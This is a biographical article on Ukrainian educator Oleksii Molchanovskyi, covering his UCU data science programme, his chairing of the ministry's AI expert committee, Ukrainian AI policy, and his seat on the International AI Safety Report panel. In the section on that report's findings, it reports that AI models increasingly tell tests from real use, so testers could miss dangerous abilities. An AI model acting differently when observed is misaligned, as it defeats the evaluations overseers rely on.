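# Oleksii Molchanovskyi: data science at Ukrainian Catholic University and advice to the Ukrainian state on AI

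## His career and the data science programme at Ukrainian Catholic University

Oleksii Molchanovskyi is a Ukrainian computing educator who directs innovation at Ukrainian Catholic University (UCU) and advises the Ukrainian government on artificial intelligence (AI). Before that he ran a master's programme in data science, which uses statistics and software to draw predictions and conclusions from large amounts of data. His name in Ukrainian is Олексій Молчановський, and some English-language sources spell it Oleksiy Molchanovsky.

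UCU is a small private university in Lviv, in western Ukraine. The Ministry of Digital Transformation (the ministry) is the government department for online public services and for policy on AI. His posts, with the dates at which sources show him in them, are these:

- Until 2015: teacher at Kyiv Polytechnic Institute (KPI), a technical university in the capital.
- About 2018: academic director of UCU's data science master's programme, three years or so after his move to Lviv.
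- 2019: proceedings chair and local organiser of a master's symposium on machine learning.
- 2025: contributor to the International AI Safety Report, a scientific review of advanced AI's capabilities and risks, as Ukraine's nominee on its advisory panel.
- September 2025: head of UCU's Innovation Office.
- April 2026: chairman of the expert committee that advises the ministry on AI, and Director of Innovation at UCU, according to the Ministry of Digital Transformation of Ukraine's *AI Committee* page.

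He also led the team that assessed Ukraine's AI readiness for UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture. He cannot have been chairman before 2022 unless he shared the post, because the biographical page *Vitaliy Goncharuk* lists Goncharuk, a technology entrepreneur, as chairman from 2019 to 2022.

### From Kyiv to Lviv

Molchanovskyi taught at KPI for nearly a decade, so he started teaching in about 2006. The sources found don't list his degrees or the subjects he taught there, and none shows him working in industry.

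The fullest account of his first years in Lviv is an undated profile in The Odessa Review by Luke Smith, an editor at the magazine. Smith writes that the master's programme began in 2015 and that two cohorts had graduated. If the first students enrolled that autumn on a two-year course, the second cohort finished in 2018 and the third in 2019. Smith therefore probably met him in 2018, and the cargo shorts and flip-flops in the opening paragraph suggest it was summer.

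It is less clear who founded the programme. Smith calls Molchanovskyi its academic director and names no founder. *UCU lecturer calls on Ukrainian companies to share their AI implementation cases*, a September 2025 news item on the Ukrainian technology site dev.ua, credits him with founding it. Both descriptions could be true, since he arrived in Lviv the year the programme began and could have started it before running it. But the credit rests on half a sentence written ten years later, and colleagues may have had as large a part. It is safe to say only that the programme dates from 2015 and that he was running it by the time its second cohort had graduated.

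The UCU programme may not have been the first of its kind in Ukraine. KPI's *Master's Educational and Professional Programme* describes Oleg Chertov, a professor there, as a pioneer of the country's first university-level programme in data science, though KPI is praising its own staff and gives no year. Smith does not claim that UCU was first. If KPI is right, Molchanovskyi left an institution that already taught data science, or soon would, to teach it differently at UCU.

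### How the master's programme worked

The programme belongs to UCU's Faculty of Applied Sciences. The faculty's own entry on the course-listing site Masterstudies, *Faculty of Applied Sciences*, lists the programme as two years long and data science as a specialism within a computer science master's.

Molchanovskyi drafted each year's curriculum from those of Stanford and other leading universities, then went through the draft with executives of IT companies in Lviv. The executives could point out material that had little to do with jobs in western Ukraine, while starting from academic curricula reduced the risk of teaching little beyond the tools local firms were using that year. Smith gives no example of a course that the executives added or removed, so their influence is hard to judge.

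It probably shows most in the courses unrelated to mathematics, which included "Making Innovation Happen", "Teamwork" and "Design Thinking". Tanya Batsenko, a student on the programme, told Smith that the contact with industry made a great difference, and praised the teaching in communication and critical thinking.

Classes took up three days every other week so that students could keep their jobs. Some students came straight from a bachelor's degree. Others were in their mid-twenties and working full time, or in their thirties with years of professional experience. The timetable also let the programme recruit from a wider area, and two thirds of the students came from outside Lviv. Most of them had moved to the city, but some commuted, mainly from Kyiv, and one travelled from Kharkiv, thirteen hours each way by train.

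Tuition was 3,000 euros, which Smith thought steep for many Ukrainians, though he does not specify whether that covered a year or the whole degree. According to dev.ua, the average salary of a data scientist rose from $700 in 2015 to $3,200 in 2024. If these figures are monthly, as published Ukrainian IT salaries usually are, the fee equalled more than four months' pay in the year the programme opened. Someone already in the industry could save that much, but a new graduate without a job would have found it much harder.

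Companies covered some of the cost. The software company Ciklum sponsored a scholarship, and both Ciklum and Grammarly, which makes an AI-based writing assistant, had recruitment posters all over the campus. Later, dev.ua reported that the software company MacPaw would pay scholarships to nine UCU students for a year and let them do AI research with the company, though these students may not have been on the master's programme.

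UCU regularly invited professors from abroad to lecture. Tanya Martynyuk, another master's student, said that the summer school alone had brought many of them, some from New York University, and that she had asked a few to supervise her work remotely. For a small university, this is a cheap way to give students contacts that its permanent staff may not have. The Lviv Data Science Summer School was still running in August 2025, when it included a session on machine learning in agriculture, according to *Talks*, UCU lecturer Kosovan's list of public appearances. By then it lasted six days, compared with about two weeks when Martynyuk attended.

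### Students as clients, universities as competitors

Molchanovskyi regarded his students as clients to whom he provided a service. In The Odessa Review, Smith presents this view as the reason for both the timetable and the choice of courses. Someone who pays 3,000 euros and works full time needs classes that fit around the job, and will want skills that employers pay for.

A familiar objection to this way of thinking is that clients usually know what they want to buy, whereas students do not yet know the subject, and a teacher who sets out to please them may leave out the difficult parts. Molchanovskyi's way of writing the curriculum partly answers this, because he started from what strong universities teach rather than what applicants asked for. The employers' review is harder to defend on this ground, because Lviv executives have an interest in graduates who are useful to Lviv firms next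 year, which may differ from what serves a student over a whole career.

Some of the practices he valued at UCU treated students more like junior colleagues than clients. Master's students worked as teaching assistants on the undergraduate programmes, which he considered particularly important because it created a sense of comradeship. Staff and students ate in the same cafeteria, whereas Ukrainian state universities often have separate dining areas for younger students, older students and faculty. He also told Smith that the KPI campus was usually empty by five in the afternoon, while UCU students worked well into the night. Smith took this as evidence of enthusiasm, and it may be, but people who come to campus for three days a fortnight also have a practical reason to stay late.

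Molchanovskyi thought competition would improve universities as it improves companies. Several master's programmes in AI were in preparation in Kharkiv, and he was optimistic about what they would do for the field. UCU had also applied for a grant under Erasmus, the European Union's education programme, which he and his team planned to use to set up a network of high-quality master's programmes around Ukraine. These would, in effect, compete with his own. No report has turned up on whether the grant was awarded or the network was set up.

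Rival programmes did appear at other universities. American University Kyiv was promoting a data science programme by March 2023, according to its news item *The education and career of a data specialist today* (2023). In Lviv itself, the state technical university offered a master's for 2024 entry that takes one year and four months, according to Lviv Polytechnic's *Data Science*. Karazin University's *New Interdisciplinary Master's Degree Program* (2025) describes a later programme in Kharkiv, run jointly by the university's departments of informatics and mathematics.

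This competition is fairly gentle. Ukraine has a limited number of people who can teach the subject at this level, and the universities share them. Oleksandr Romanko, for example, who directed the American University Kyiv programme, appears on the ministry's list of expert committee members as a professor at both that university and UCU. It is unclear whether competition has improved any of the degrees. For Molchanovskyi's mechanism to work, applicants must be able to tell a good programme from a bad one, and the public evidence for that is poor even in UCU's case.

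### How good was it?

Smith wrote that many people already called the UCU degree the best IT master's in Ukraine, but named none of them. Molchanovskyi replied, "We believe this is true. But, you know, we're biased". DOU, a popular Ukrainian site for IT workers, could not rank the programme because too few people had graduated.

The most specific claim was Molchanovskyi's statement that his incoming students ranked highest in the country in mathematics on national standardised tests. Smith accepted this as proof that UCU drew the best students in Ukraine, but did not name the test or give any scores. Even if the claim is right, it describes the students when they entered the programme and cannot show how much they learned there. A degree that admits the country's strongest mathematicians should produce strong graduates under almost any curriculum.

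He also expected UCU graduates to be working at the cutting edge of AI at companies such as Google and Facebook within a few years. The faculty's entry on Masterstudies describes its graduates as successful employees of world-renowned IT companies, but this is advertising copy with no names or numbers to support it. No count of graduates or later DOU ranking has turned up.

There is better evidence that the programme survived and kept its character. A doctoral student at the faculty, whose personal site is called reirei-00, completed the data science master's with honours in 2025. The student already had a 2015 master's in radio engineering from Kharkiv and had risen from software testing to team lead at a French start-up. Molchanovskyi had designed the timetable for students like this a decade earlier. The student's doctorate, on making trained AI systems forget particular data, is also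 a sign of change, because it shows that by 2025 a graduate could stay at the faculty for a PhD. In about 2018 Martynyuk had planned to go abroad for one and then return to work on Ukrainian education.

Molchanovskyi's publications reflect a career in teaching and organising. A database of computer science papers, in its entry *Oleksii Molchanovskyi*, lists at least three items between 2018 and 2025. These include the 2018 conference paper "Architecting Data Science Education", the International AI Safety Report of January 2025 and the report's first update that October. The list may be incomplete, but nothing on it presents a technical result of his own.

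His part in the 2019 symposium fits that pattern. UCU and Zaporizhzhia National University, in south-eastern Ukraine, organised the symposium for master's research in machine learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn patterns from examples. *Committees*, the opening matter of the proceedings, lists Molchanovskyi as proceedings chair, web chair and one of three local organisers in Lviv. Yaroslav Prytula of UCU was general chair, and Vadim Ermolayev of Zaporizhzhia led the 35-member programme committee, which included Molchanovskyi.

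The committee's membership is also the best surviving record of the network around the degree. About a third of its members gave a company as their affiliation, including people from Samsung, Google and Grammarly, and thirteen worked outside Ukraine. Grammarly and ELEKS, an outsourcing firm based in Lviv, were sponsors. Mariana Romanyshyn, a Grammarly linguist who served on the programme committee, later joined the ministry's expert committee on AI.

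### The innovation post and the 2025 course

By September 2025 Molchanovskyi headed UCU's Innovation Office. No source was found for the date of his appointment or the work of the office. It is unclear whether he still helped run the master's programme, but he still taught on it. That month he announced on Facebook an introductory AI course for the data science students, and dev.ua reported the announcement because he was looking for companies to take part.

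The course deliberately left out technical depth. Molchanovskyi wanted students to understand what he called the "AI ecosystem": how the technology affects society and business, how it is developing, where it might go next and what threats it brings. In the practical half, a company would submit a business task, and a team of students would spend two to three months working out whether it made sense to use AI for it. They would study products already on the market and how the company might fit one into its processes, rather than build models. Each company had to stay in regular contact with its team. Applications closed on 12 September, and Molchanovskyi expected about five projects.

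He described the offer to companies as a chance "to test the hypothesis" that they should adopt AI at all. By that standard, a team that advises against a purchase has done its job as well as one that recommends it. This is a useful habit for students who otherwise learn to build AI systems, and who will soon face employers and vendors with reasons to favour adoption. One weakness is that companies that volunteer are likely to be keen on AI already, and students may hesitate to disappoint them. No report has appeared on which companies took part or what the teams concluded.

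In the early years he had taken his curriculum to Lviv executives for comment, and now he went further and asked companies for the problems themselves. In about 2018 he talked about graduates who would work at the frontier of AI inside the largest American companies. But the 2025 course prepared students for a more common situation, in which an ordinary Ukrainian firm has to decide whether to use a model that somebody else has built.

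In the same announcement he wrote that large language models and deep learning "are far from the only scenario" for the future of AI. Deep learning trains neural networks with many layers, and its best-known products are large language models, the systems behind chatbots. The remark is an aside in a course description, and he did not name an alternative or predict that the current approach would fail. Teaching more than the dominant technology still makes sense, because students who know only that technology have little to fall back on if another overtakes it.

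A month later UCU opened a research centre on much the same subjects. dev.ua's *UCU launches Center for Data, AI and Society* lists its four areas of work as responsible AI, the use of data in educational research, the resilience of society and its information, and computational methods in social science. The centre grew partly out of almost four years of work with New York University's Center for Responsible AI. Their joint programme had involved more than a hundred students from over 20 Ukrainian universities and produced 50 research projects. The centre is headed by Tetyana Zakharchenko, who runs UCU's bachelor's programme in computer science and sits on the ministry's expert committee. No source mentions a role for Molchanovskyi in the centre.

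## Chairing the ministry's expert committee on AI

Molchanovskyi chairs the Expert Advisory Committee on the Development of Artificial Intelligence in Ukraine, which gives the ministry outside advice on AI policy. The committee can only advise, and its involvement is visible in only some of Ukraine's main AI policies.

### What the chair can do

The committee's regulation is ministry order No. 28 of 21 December 2019. A 2023 revision also exists, but the date and number are blank in the copy found, so it is unclear whether or when it took effect.

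The committee advises the ministry on how AI should develop in Ukraine and has the right to see draft rules on the subject. It meets quarterly. Members elect the chair by open vote for a two-year term and may re-elect the same person. The chair can propose new members and has the deciding vote in a tie.

A meeting needs half the committee's members for a quorum, which is 18 of the 35 listed in April 2026. If only 18 attend, 10 votes, or fewer than a third of the membership, can carry a decision. The chair decides ties. The ministry does not have to follow the committee's decisions, even unanimous ones.

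The chair's most useful power is probably proposing members, because it shapes the committee's advice for years, while a casting vote matters only in a tie. The right to see drafts is also useful, since officials can still change a text easily before they publish it. But comments at that stage usually leave no public record, so the committee's influence is hard to follow from outside.

### Members and subgroups

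The ministry lists 35 people on the committee, nine of them with a university post. Three of those nine, including Molchanovskyi, are affiliated with UCU. At least six of the 35 are lawyers. Others work for companies such as Grammarly and the steel group Metinvest, or for civil society groups, and one teaches computer science at a school in Lviv. Anyone can apply to join through the committee's web page.

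Two members work for the ministry: the secretary, Anastasiia Bystrytska, and Oleh Dubno, who manages its AI unit. Through them, the committee's advice can quickly reach the people who write the drafts. Their presence also means that members who criticise the ministry do so in front of its employees.

The committee has four subgroups:

- AI and public administration, under Andrii Zablovskyi of the Swedish-Ukrainian Chamber of Commerce.
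- Education and AI, under Dmytro Chumachenko of the National Aerospace University in Kharkiv.
- Defence and security, under Andrii Latysh, who heads data science for a non-profit in the defence sector.
- AI regulation, under Tymofiy Mylovanov, president of the Kyiv School of Economics.

Mylovanov also co-chairs the whole committee, so regulation is more his subject than Molchanovskyi's. It would be a mistake to attribute the committee's views on regulation to Molchanovskyi without further evidence.

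Subgroups can publish their own work. In August 2023 the security and defence group issued *Regarding critical development priorities technologies of artificial intelligence* (2023), a set of recommendations on which AI technologies Ukraine should develop first in that field. The group based them on the government's 2020 concept for AI development and on the threats facing the country. Vitaliy Goncharuk, the committee's former chairman, headed the group at the time.

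### When he became chairman

No source was found for the date of Molchanovskyi's election. Rebellion Research's *Ai in Ukraine* (2021) names Goncharuk as head of the committee in February 2021, and he stayed until 2022. He served longer than one two-year term, so the committee presumably re-elected him before he left to run the security group.

If the committee kept to its term limits, whoever chaired it in April 2026 had been elected no earlier than April 2024. If Molchanovskyi took over directly from Goncharuk, he would have needed re-election in 2024 and again in 2026. No report of a 2026 vote or of a successor has turned up. He may well still be chairman in December 2026, but the latest page that shows him in the post is from April 2026.

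### The roadmap and the White Paper

The ministry announced its plan for regulating AI on 6 October 2023, in *Artificial intelligence regulation in Ukraine*. It wanted to prepare companies for a Ukrainian counterpart to the European Union's AI Act, which places heavier duties on riskier AI systems. The roadmap, *Дорожня карта з регулювання штучного інтелекту в Україні*, calls the approach "bottom-up" because voluntary measures come first and the law comes last.

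Mykhailo Fedorov, the minister at the time, explained the steps in *Ukraine’s AI road map seeks to balance innovation and security*, an article for the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank. For two to three years, companies would face no mandatory requirements or penalties. The state would instead give them a way to assess the risks of their own products, a supervised "sandbox" for testing them against future law, and guidelines for responsible use. Companies could also sign voluntary codes of conduct. Legislation in line with the AI Act would follow.

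Fedorov argued that early rules are risky in a field that changes quickly, and that alignment with EU law would let Ukrainian companies enter European markets easily. The second argument is weaker than it looks, because a Ukrainian firm that sells an AI system in the EU has to comply with the AI Act regardless of Ukrainian law. It therefore gains much more from help with compliance now than from a Ukrainian copy of the Act later.

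A voluntary phase also protects people only from the companies that take part. Mezha's *Ethical implementation of AI* reports that 14 Ukrainian IT companies set up a self-regulatory organisation and committed to a code of conduct. The ministry's later draft strategy counts 243 AI companies in Ukraine in 2023. Even if all 14 were among them, they would make up only about one in seventeen, though the ministry describes the signatories as leading firms.

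The White Paper of June 2024 gives the details of the plan. According to a summary in AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, *White Paper on AI Regulation in Ukraine 2024 (Stages 1 and 2)* (2024), the paper proposes a method for assessing the effect of AI on human rights, general and sectoral recommendations, and voluntary codes. EU rules would then come in gradually, and Ukraine would create a supervisory body before joining the EU. AGORA lists the paper as "enacted", which could mislead, because the title page of Rumiantsev's *White Paper on Artificial Intelligence Regulation in Ukraine* (2024) calls it a version for consultation and analytical material, and notes that it isn't a public policy document in the legal sense.

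Hordii Rumiantsev, the lawyer who wrote the White Paper, was a member of the expert committee by April 2026, but it is unclear whether he joined before or after writing it. The Ukrainian edition, *Біла книга з регулювання ШІ в Україні* (2024), acknowledges funding from American and British aid programmes and attributes the opinions to the author. No source shows that the committee voted on the roadmap or the White Paper, or that Molchanovskyi worked on either.

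The committee's role is clearer in the updated glossary of AI terms, which the ministry wrote jointly with the committee as part of carrying out the roadmap and White Paper. In October 2025 the ministry said the update was under way. The committee is named as co-author, but Molchanovskyi's own contribution to the glossary is unknown.

A law's definition of an AI system helps determine which software the law covers. The EU's definition requires that the system *infer* from its input how to produce an output, which helps to separate AI from ordinary software. The March 2026 draft of the AI strategy to 2030 kept that element. The June draft dropped it and describes a system that forms outputs based on input data, which much conventional software also does. The change matters little in a strategy, but the same wording in an AI law could cover programs that nobody meant to regulate.

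### Recommendations for universities

In April 2025 the ministry and the Ministry of Education and Science published guidance for higher education, *Рекомендації щодо відповідального впровадження та використання технологій штучного інтелекту* (2025). The guidance advises universities against banning generative AI, which it compares to banning calculators or computers. It also describes an exhaustive list of permitted tasks as pointless. It recommends that each university write a policy defining what counts as academic misconduct and what happens when someone breaks the rules by accident.

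The guidance includes a procedure for assessing risks, a checklist for choosing a system and a sample policy with a scale of acceptable use. Its principles come from a 2019 European Commission expert group. For instance, a university that uses automated grading should have teachers review and approve the results.

The calculator comparison is too simple, because a calculator rarely gives a wrong answer that looks right, and the guidance itself treats spotting and reducing such errors as the most important skill in working with generative AI. The guidance is more convincing when it predicts that entry-level jobs will become scarcer and that universities will have to provide more first work experience through projects and simulations. Molchanovskyi's course with companies that September was an example of such experience.

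After the glossary, this document has the best evidence of committee involvement. Its credits thank the expert committee for its advice, along with UCU and about a dozen other bodies. Four of the 15 people in the working group were on the committee's list a year later: Chumachenko, Dubno, the privacy lawyer Artem Kobrin and UCU's Tetyana Zakharchenko. Molchanovskyi could have contributed through the committee or UCU, but he is not among the 15 and the credits do not name him.

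The ministry published further guidance in October 2026, this time for researchers. *Штучний інтелект ніколи не стане співавтором* ("Artificial intelligence will never become a co-author") rules out naming an AI system as an author and forbids reviewers to delegate their assessments to one. Editors may not reject a paper solely because an automatic detector flags the text. The ministry worked on the guidance with an "expert group", which it does not identify.

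### The AI strategy to 2030

The AI strategy is the broadest of these policies, and most of its identifiable developers were not on the committee. UNN's *Kyiv Discussed Ukraine's Artificial Intelligence Development Strategy* describes a meeting between the developers and the IT industry in late August, evidently in 2025. The developers included Siim Sikkut and Sigrit Siht of the Estonian consultancy Digital Nation, the minister's adviser Luukas Ilves, and ministry staff. Dubno was one of the staff, so at least one committee member was close to the drafting. The "AI Committee" in that report is not Molchanovskyi's but a separate group within the IT Ukraine Association, a trade body.

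The ministry invited comments on a draft on 30 March 2026, in *The Path to AI Development by 2030*. Ten days earlier, the IT Ukraine Association (2026) reported on an online roundtable about AI development held by the ministry's Public Council, another advisory body.

The March draft, *Стратегія розвитку штучного інтелекту України на період до 2030 року*, puts adoption first. The state would create demand for AI, learn from using it, and spend less time on long planning cycles. The figures in the draft explain the choice. In 2025, 42% of adults reported using AI tools, but only 4.6% of businesses used at least one AI function. Ukraine ranked 41st in the Oxford Insights index of government AI readiness, up from 54th a year earlier, and did worse on infrastructure and private-sector adoption than on governance.

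The draft's assessment of the supply of expertise is less favourable. It lists 106 university programmes in AI and about 5,200 specialists, most of whom work in computer vision and related defence work and have limited experience of large language models. Universities lack money, graphics processors and large datasets, some of their curricula are out of date, and many senior lecturers and doctoral students have left since 2022. Spending on research and development is about 0.3% of national income, against 2.3% in the EU. These shortages are familiar to Molchanovskyi, who has spent a decade training data scientists, and they will limit any plan that depends on Ukrainian firms building their own AI.

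By June the ministry had a formal version ready for the Cabinet, *Стратегія розвитку штучного інтелекту в Україні на період до 2030 року*. It sets out three stages. The first is defence, because the war has already produced AI for drones, intelligence, cyber defence and logistics, and the skills can transfer to civilian use. The second covers public administration and priority sectors such as education, health and energy, with the state as the main customer. In the third, Ukraine would export AI services and join the European digital market.

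On regulation, the June draft follows the roadmap. It lists the results of the voluntary stage, including the sandbox, the code of conduct and ten sets of sectoral recommendations. Under the draft, Ukraine would bring its law fully into line with the AI Act between 2027 and 2030. Ukraine does not yet have an independent regulator to supervise the market, and the draft calls for one with a budget and expert staff.

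An operational plan for 2026–2028, *Операційний план заходів з реалізації у 2026-2028 роках Стратегії розвитку штучного інтелекту* (2026), assigns each measure a deadline and a responsible government body. The economy ministry, for example, has until December 2027 to provide guidance to businesses that adopt AI.

The public consultation ran from 15 to 30 June and drew one respondent, TELAS, an association of telecoms operators. The ministry's report on the consultation, *Звіт про результати публічного громадського обговорення проекту розпорядження Кабінету Міністрів України* (2026), covers three proposals. The ministry agreed to name the dependence of state information resources on foreign cloud services as a threat, and to specify that the new regulator must not duplicate the powers of other bodies. It refused to add a sentence saying that state platforms should not lead to a state monopoly.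 It replied that competition law already covers monopolies and that the platforms are meant to improve government services, not to compete with business.

The refusal is legally defensible but doesn't fully address the concern, because a state that is the main buyer of AI and also builds its own can squeeze out private suppliers without breaking any competition rule. Companies had already had the roundtable and the March call for comments, which makes the single response less damning. Still, two weeks of consultation and a response from one trade association are little scrutiny for a national strategy, which makes the expert committee's right to see drafts more valuable. No source shows how the committee used that right here, or what Molchanovskyi thought of the text.

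On 20 August a new minister, Ferchuk, presented her plans to the Verkhovna Rada Committee on Digital Transformation. According to the committee's transcript, *Стенограма засідання Комітету Верховної Ради України з питань цифрової трансформації* (2026), she said the strategy was still in development. She wanted to measure success at the end of 2027 by Ukraine's position in rankings of AI readiness.

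InternetUA's *Штучний інтелект заговорить українською* (2026) reports that on 11 November the Cabinet approved rules for a Ukrainian dataset that developers can use to train language models. No approval of the strategy itself had been found by early December 2026, so it remains a draft, and the first year of its operational plan is nearly over.

### The Chief AI Officer is a different post

News reports about "the head of AI" at the ministry refer to the Chief AI Officer, not the committee's chair. The Chief AI Officer is a salaried official who runs the ministry's *WINWIN AI Center of Excellence*, set up to build AI products for the state and create a national language model. The committee's chair has no comparable staff or products and is probably unpaid, since *Vitaliy Goncharuk* lists the position among Goncharuk's pro-bono roles.

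In the ministry's *AI agents, WIN-WIN partnerships and a homegrown LLM* (January 2026), Chief AI Officer Danylo Tsvok repeated the goal of making Ukraine one of the world's top three AI countries by 2030. By the end of March he had moved to the Ministry of Defence to lead its new AI centre, according to Komersant Ukrainian's *AI specialists from the Ministry of Digital Transformation have moved*. Fedorov, by then defence minister, announced the move.

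Roman Kyslyi replaced Tsvok in May. He has worked for Deloitte and Visa, and Kyiv Polytechnic Institute (2026), where Molchanovskyi used to teach, describes him as one of its lecturers and graduates. According to dev.ua's *The Ministry of Digital Affairs has appointed Chief AI Officer*, his main projects include the assistant in the Diia public services app and an "agentic state", in which AI agents automate whole government processes. He also inherits the top-three goal. Ukraine gained 13 places in the Oxford Insights index in a year but would have to climb another 38 to reach third. Its weakest scores are in areas that a ministry does not control, such as business adoption.

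In a June interview with Lev Shevchenko of the news channel 24 Kanal, *Від цього залежить наше майбутнє* (2026), Kyslyi argued that Ukraine must not be cautious in developing AI.

### The argument over regulation

No interview was found in which Molchanovskyi discusses regulation or national strategy. His opinions cannot be inferred from his chairmanship, because the committee may outvote him and the ministry may reject the committee's advice. Any account of the public debate has to rely on what other people have said.

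Some in business want the law put off for much longer. dev.ua's *Borodatyuk called on the Ukrainian authorities to postpone strict regulation of AI* reports that Artem Borodatyuk, founder of the FRACTAL group of companies, asked for strict regulation to be delayed by at least ten years to leave room for research and new products. The ministry shares part of his concern. In June 2025 Fedorov said Ukraine's AI market was not developed enough to need strict rules, and that the country would not adopt European acts word for word, according to NV's *Ukraine will not mirror EU AI rules* (2025). But he accepted that companies using AI and data need some legal framework.

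The ministry has sounded keener on EU rules in Brussels. *Ukraine joins the European AI Board* (2025) describes how it attended a board meeting as an observer in October 2025 and presented its plans for adopting the AI Act. By June 2026 it had announced a move from self-regulation to a full AI law aligned with EU rules, according to the Judicial and Legal Newspaper's *Ukraine Plans to Integrate AI into Government Bodies by 2030* (2026), and a working group under the parliamentary committee had met to prepare a bill. That is within the two to three years the roadmap allowed.

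Two months later Ferchuk told the parliamentary committee she fully supported work on the bill, but would look at European experience "carefully". She considered the EU's approach very strict and thought it did little to speed up AI products, though she gave no figures. She also said Ukraine was obliged to draft the law. This obligation is the best answer to Borodatyuk, because a country that wants to join the EU cannot leave one of the EU's major laws aside for a decade. The ministry can still choose how quickly to phase in the duties and how much to help small firms, and an expert committee could be useful on both questions.

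## Two international assessments of AI

Molchanovskyi is one of about 30 nominees who comment on drafts of the International AI Safety Report, which reviews the scientific evidence on the most capable AI systems, wherever they were developed. He also led the team that carried out UNESCO's readiness assessment for Ukraine, which examines how well prepared the country is to use AI ethically.

### How Ukraine got a seat

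The safety report grew out of the AI Safety Summit that the British government held at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Representatives of 29 governments attended, according to *Ukraine signed international declaration on AI safety* (2023), by Ukraine's Ministry of Digital Transformation. Deputy minister Georgiy Dubynskiy represented Ukraine, which signed the Bletchley Declaration, an agreement between governments to cooperate on AI safety research. He said that AI could improve cybersecurity but also make attacks easier and more successful, and that regulation should not stop the technology from developing. The ministry had published its own roadmap with much the same aim less than a month earlier.

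The British government then commissioned Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist in Montreal, to chair the report, which it later described as one of the summit's key commitments. The advisory panel had seats for the 30 countries invited to Bletchley and for the UN, the OECD and the EU, so Ukraine has its place more because it was invited than because it signed.

The panel advises the chair on the content of the *International AI Safety Report*, and its members share and promote the findings in their own countries, according to the UK government's notice of the panel's members.

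Governments nominated people from very different positions to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025), including Canada's chief science adviser, an official from the US Department of Commerce, a Sony executive for Japan and a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Ukraine nominated Molchanovskyi, an outside adviser. The list of contributors gives his affiliation as the expert committee, not UCU, which suggests that he owes the nomination to his work for the ministry.

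He had joined by May 2024, when the interim *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024) listed him for Ukraine. He also appears in the January 2025 edition and in the British notice updated on 4 July 2025. That notice lists him as chair of the expert committee, so he held the post at least nine months before the ministry's April 2026 page showed him in it.

The contributors' page of the latest edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), lists the panel only by country and organisation. Ukraine is listed, and the edition's suggested citation includes Molchanovskyi's name, so the latest evidence of his membership is from February 2026.

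Ukraine and most other countries kept the same nominee from the interim edition to July 2025, but Britain and the United States changed theirs. By 2026 the panel had shrunk to 29 countries, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026) on Bengio's website, and the printed list does not include the United States.

### What the panel does

The safety report is about general-purpose AI, meaning systems that can do many kinds of task, such as the models behind chatbots. It covers their capabilities, their risks and how developers and governments can reduce those risks. It does not recommend policies.

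The panel could influence the report most at the beginning. In the interim edition, Bengio thanked the panel's members for helping to set the scope and later commenting on the full draft. It is unclear whether Molchanovskyi had joined in time to discuss the scope.

For the 2026 edition, the panel gave "technical feedback only". Outside specialists read the early drafts. The panel, a group of senior advisers, and representatives of companies and civil society then reviewed a consolidated draft. The writers took up comments where they thought it appropriate and had full discretion over the text.

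More than 100 experts contributed to that edition, so one member's influence is probably small. None of Molchanovskyi's comments on the drafts are public.

### What membership shows about his views

All three editions carry a disclaimer that the text does not represent the views of individual advisers or of the governments that supported the work. A passage on loss of control over AI, for example, is not evidence of what Molchanovskyi or the Ukrainian government thinks.

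The panel's procedures, as summarised in the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* (2024) notice, allow the report to record members' dissenting views when efforts to reach consensus fail. But a member who raised no formal dissent may still have had doubts, or may have left a chapter to people who knew its subject better.

The contributors came closest to a joint statement in the January 2025 edition, where they wrote that they continued to disagree on questions "minor and major" about AI's capabilities, its risks and how to reduce them, but considered the report essential for improving their collective understanding. Molchanovskyi's being listed as a contributor shows that he agreed with about that much. He evidently thought the work worth his time through three editions, but he could have thought so while holding almost any opinion on how dangerous AI will become.

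In January 2026, after two workshops for the UNESCO assessment, Molchanovskyi said they had brought out both Ukraine's strengths and its risks in AI development. PMCG, the consultancy that ran the workshops, paraphrased his remark in a news item, *Shaping Ethical AI Readiness in Ukraine* (2026), which does not specify the risks. His 2025 course for data science students also covered threats from AI, but there is no public list of them.

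### The findings and who hears about them in Ukraine

The 2026 edition sorts risks into three groups:

- Malicious use includes fraud, manipulation, cyberattacks, and help with biological or chemical weapons.
- Malfunctions range from unreliable answers to loss of control over a system.
- Systemic risks are broader effects on society, such as changes in the labour market and the weakening of people's autonomy.

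Some of these findings bear directly on Ukraine. Bengio and colleagues report that groups associated with states use AI tools in cyber operations, a danger similar to the one Dubynskiy described at Bletchley. They also found that models had become more likely to distinguish tests from real use, so testers could miss a dangerous ability before release. That is a reason to put less trust in developers' tests, which a Ukrainian ministry or company will usually have to rely on when it buys a foreign model.

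The edition also describes an "evidence dilemma". AI improves quickly while evidence about its risks builds up slowly, so governments risk locking in rules that do not work if they act early and leaving people exposed to serious harm if they wait. Ukraine's roadmap, which puts voluntary measures before a law, is one response to this. The safety report makes no policy recommendations, so neither the ministry nor its critics can cite it as an endorsement of their position.

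A panel member is well placed to explain all this to Ukrainian officials, companies and students, which is the panel's second duty. No talk or article was found in which Molchanovskyi presents the findings in Ukraine. He may have done so in lectures, committee meetings or private briefings, which may leave no public record.

The ministry did little to help at the start. Bengio's team presented the interim edition at the second AI summit, in Seoul in May 2024. The news item about the summit from the Ministry of Digital Transformation of Ukraine, *Ukraine joins global cooperation on safe AI development* (2024), mentions neither the report nor Molchanovskyi. It concentrates on the ministerial statement that Ukraine joined there, which sets safety, innovation and inclusiveness as goals. Dubynskiy again represented Ukraine.

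Australia shows that the job can take little effort. The Australian Government's web page *International AI safety report 2026* (2025, updated June 2026) names the country's panel member, Liming Zhu, lists the Australian organisations that contributed and summarises the findings. Companies and officials would learn from a similar page in Ukrainian that the report exists and whom they could ask about it.

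### UNESCO's readiness assessment

The 2026 safety report left out several subjects covered in the previous edition, including bias, privacy and copyright, to concentrate on risks from the most advanced systems. Bias and the protection of people's rights are central to UNESCO's work on AI. In November 2021 its 193 member states adopted the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence, and UNESCO then developed the Readiness Assessment Methodology to help countries carry it out.

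The method covers five areas:

- law and regulation
- society and culture
- science and education
- the economy
- technology and infrastructure

Unlike the Oxford Insights ranking, it describes a country's strengths and gaps and gives recommendations for that country. A rise in the ranking, such as the one the Ministry of Digital Transformation of Ukraine reported in *+14 spots in a year*, is easier to announce, but a list of gaps is more useful to someone drafting a law or a budget.

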